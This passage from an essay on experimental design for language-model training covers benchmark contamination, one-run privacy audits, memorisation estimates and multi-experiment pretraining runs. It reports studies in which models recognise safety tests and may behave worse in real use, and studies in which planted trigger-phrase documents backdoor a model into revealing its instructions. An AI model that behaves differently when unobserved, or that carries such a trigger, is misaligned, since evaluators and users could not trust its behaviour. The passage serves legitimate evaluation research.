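C is the amount of computing used in pretraining, c is the amount below which a model can only guess, and α is how fast accuracy rises above c. N is 1 if the developer trained the model after November 2023 and 0 otherwise, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing. θ was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

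The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for the first test and about 600,000 mathematics problems for the second. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on some similar material.

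The practice did not hide every difference between models, since accuracy still rose steadily with computing afterwards. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the gap deliberately. They gave practice to copies of the older models, which opened up gaps of 9 and 22 points between the copies and the untouched originals. When they gave both groups further practice, the gaps closed.

The advantage also depended on the format of the questions. On two other tests, which score a model by the probability it assigns to each possible answer, newer models did no better than older ones. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points, which shows that they were better at multiple choice but not that they knew more.

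König and colleagues point out that with equal practice, the study measures how well a model adapts to the test instead of what it learned in pretraining. For many purposes that is more useful to know, since developers usually adapt a base model before releasing it.

Safety tests have the same weakness, because developers can read the published ones and a newer model may have been trained on similar situations without becoming safer in others. Fine-tuning every model on the same safety examples before testing would remove this advantage, but the test would then measure how easily each model can be made safe rather than how safe it is as released. Outsiders also can't fine-tune a model freely if its developer keeps the parameters private.

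A newer model may also look safer because it recognises tests. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. A model asked to do something very dangerous may suspect a test wherever it is. If it would meet the same tasks in real use, it should be just as suspicious there, so the test can still predict its behaviour. But if it suspects a test because the file system looks artificial, it won't be suspicious in real use and may behave worse. Souly and colleagues therefore collected records of real use to compare with their tests.

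Even when a newer model is safer than an older one, comparing them doesn't show which of the many changes in training is responsible. AISI's comparison of Claude models has the same problem. Comparing more models helps only if some of the newer ones lack the safety method being studied. If they all have it, no statistical adjustment can separate its effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the same period.

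The sample of released models may be biased too. König and colleagues cite evidence that some laboratories test many variants privately and publish only the best score, which favours the laboratories that test the most variants.

The developer of the newer model can learn much more than an outsider. If the safety method is part of post-training, the developer can return to the checkpoint from before post-training and repeat that stage without the method, keeping everything else the same.

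### Tossing a coin for each training example

A single run contains a huge number of training examples, so even if researchers can never repeat the run, they can randomly choose whether to include some of them. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, use this kind of randomization to check how well a training method protects privacy. They toss a fair coin for each of a set of marked examples, often called canaries, to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, an auditor guesses which canaries the model saw, for instance by checking whether the model's error on them is unusually small. If training left no trace of individual examples, the auditor would be right about half the time.

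Steinke and colleagues audit methods that promise differential privacy. In its simplest form, this means that adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. If the promise holds, the auditor's expected share of correct guesses is at most

e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

For example, with ε = 1.1, e^ε is about 3 and the limit is 75%. If the auditor is right more often than chance could explain under that limit, the promise is false.

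The main experiment audited an image classifier with 5,000 marked examples. ε was provably at most 4, and the audit showed that it was at least 1.8. Standard audits need hundreds of training runs to find a lower bound like this, because each run gives them only one coin toss to guess. In the most accurate model audited, the marked examples lowered accuracy from 78% to 76%.

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends putting the marked examples into the run that produces the final model, so that the audit applies to the model people will use. A developer who doesn't want them in that run could add them to a second run with identical settings and audit that instead. But the two runs would not produce exactly the same model, so the result might not hold exactly for the final one.

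The weak point of auditing with a single run is interference between examples. All the examples train the same parameters, so learning one can weaken the trace of another. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* identifies this as the key barrier. Steinke and colleagues saw a similar effect when their auditor could see only the final model. Adding marked examples helped at first but eventually weakened the audit, probably because the model could not memorise them all. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) offer a way to design examples that strengthen the audit, with as little as a hundredth of the computation that earlier methods needed.

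In privacy audits, this interference makes the auditor's guesses less accurate, so the audit underestimates leakage. An audit that shows a privacy guarantee is false can therefore still be trusted, but one that finds no violation does not prove that the data are safe.

### When nobody tossed a coin

Researchers can sometimes learn from a run that nobody designed as an experiment. To measure how well a model memorises its training text, they could compare its predictions on that text with its predictions on text held out of training. This is unfair if the two kinds of text differ, for example because the developer removed duplicates from only one of them. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, avoid the problem with a difference-in-differences design, which they borrowed from economics:

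effect = (change in the score on trained text) − (change in the score on held-out text)

In an invented example, the model scores −100 on a batch of text just before training on it, and −110 on the held-out text. Higher scores mean better prediction. Some time later the scores are −92 and −106. The trained text improved by 8 and the held-out text by 4, so the effect of training on the batch is 4. Comparing only the final scores would give 14, but 10 points of that difference already existed before the model trained on the batch.

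The design requires two assumptions. The first is that, without training on the batch, the model's score on it would have improved as fast as its score on the held-out text. The second is that training on the batch has no effect before it happens, which is hard to doubt.

Lesci and colleagues applied this to the Pythia family of models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models memorised more and kept it longer, while the smallest kept nothing. Text from the end of the period they studied was memorised most strongly. This helps to explain why fine-tuning, which comes last, overstates leakage from pretraining. The pattern in the largest model could also be predicted from a model with 410 million parameters, so a small model seems to be a workable substitute for a large one on this question, at least within one family trained on the same text.

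Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, used an arbitrary cutoff in place of random assignment. Before training, a program ranks possible words and parts of words, and adds the first 32,000, for example, to the model's vocabulary as single units. The model has to build the rest from smaller pieces. Words in the vocabulary are generally more common, so comparing all of them with all the others would be unfair. But the 31,990th and 32,010th are very similar, even though only the 31,990th is in the vocabulary. By comparing words close to the cutoff, Lesci and colleagues found that including a word in the vocabulary can make a small model assign up to 17 times as much probability to the word's characters. In models with 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7.

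A laboratory could try the same design on a safety filter. If the filter removes every document with a danger score above 0.8, the laboratory can compare how well the model answers questions about documents that score 0.79 and 0.81, which should be much alike. But this would measure only the effect of removing borderline documents, not the most dangerous ones, which score far above the cutoff. It would also miss much of the filter's effect if several documents contain the same fact, because removing one of them may make no difference even when removing all of them, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do for biothreats, makes a large one.

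### Ten experiments in one run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) fitted ten experiments into one pretraining run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the text. They repeated this with three other model sizes, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters.

One experiment added the answers to some test questions to the training text. Accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point on questions that appeared four times and by 19 points on those that appeared 144 times. Another experiment added text that taught the model to reveal its instructions when it saw a trigger phrase, and this worked even in the smallest model, which had 179 million parameters. A third added mathematics problems, which taught reasoning only to models with at least 546 million parameters. Testing the smallest model alone would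 have missed this effect in the larger ones.

Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate runs, and all five reached the same broad conclusions. The experiments also had little effect on the model as a whole. On 10,000 test questions that none of the experiments had involved, the model scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the original model.

The experiments might still have affected one another. A factorial design could have measured this, but here every model received all ten treatments. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore used short runs from a saved checkpoint to check for interactions. For each experiment in turn, they trained a copy for a few steps with that experiment's data making up about 1% of the text, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They also did this once with the data from all the experiments together.

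The check can detect interactions. When the researchers used it on standard tests of language models, they found that training on the answers to an easy science test raised accuracy on a harder one by 6.2 points. They found no significant interactions among their own ten experiments, though the check did not suit one of them. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because training for a few steps from one checkpoint could miss an interaction that builds up over the 100,000 steps of the full run.

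### Why honesty does not fit into one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk think their design works best when a small change in the training text has a strong effect on a particular outcome. They advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour, or when one of them changes a large share of the text.

Some safety questions meet these conditions. A laboratory could ask whether a model repeats private text, how many times an invented fact must appear in training before the model can use it, or whether planted documents make the model misbehave when a trigger phrase appears. In each case the laboratory can keep similar texts, facts or phrases out of the training data as controls. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) extends the use of marked examples from privacy to a model's resistance to deliberately altered inputs.

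If training changes a model's general character, no topic within that run can serve as an untreated control, because the changed model produces every answer. Suppose a laboratory picks half of its customer-service topics at random and includes honesty dialogues only on those. Without the dialogues, the model would have lied in 25% of conversations on any topic. With them, it lies in 15% of conversations on the chosen topics and 17% on the others, because most of the honesty has spread. Comparing the two groups of topics shows an effect of 2 points, although the dialogues reduced lying by 10 points on the chosen topics and 8 on the others. This design underestimates a safety method more as its effects generalise more, and it would have shown no effect if the honesty had spread completely.

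The effects of harmful training can spread in the same way, as they did in the insecure-code experiments of Betley and colleagues. If a laboratory put honesty dialogues and insecure code into the same run, both would change how often the model lies, and the laboratory could not tell how much of the change came from each.

For honesty, sycophancy or scheming, the experimental unit is therefore still the whole training run. If the method is part of post-training, a laboratory can repeat that stage even for its largest model. If the method changes the pretraining text, the laboratory must repeat the experiment on smaller models and then check the prediction from those models against its one large run.
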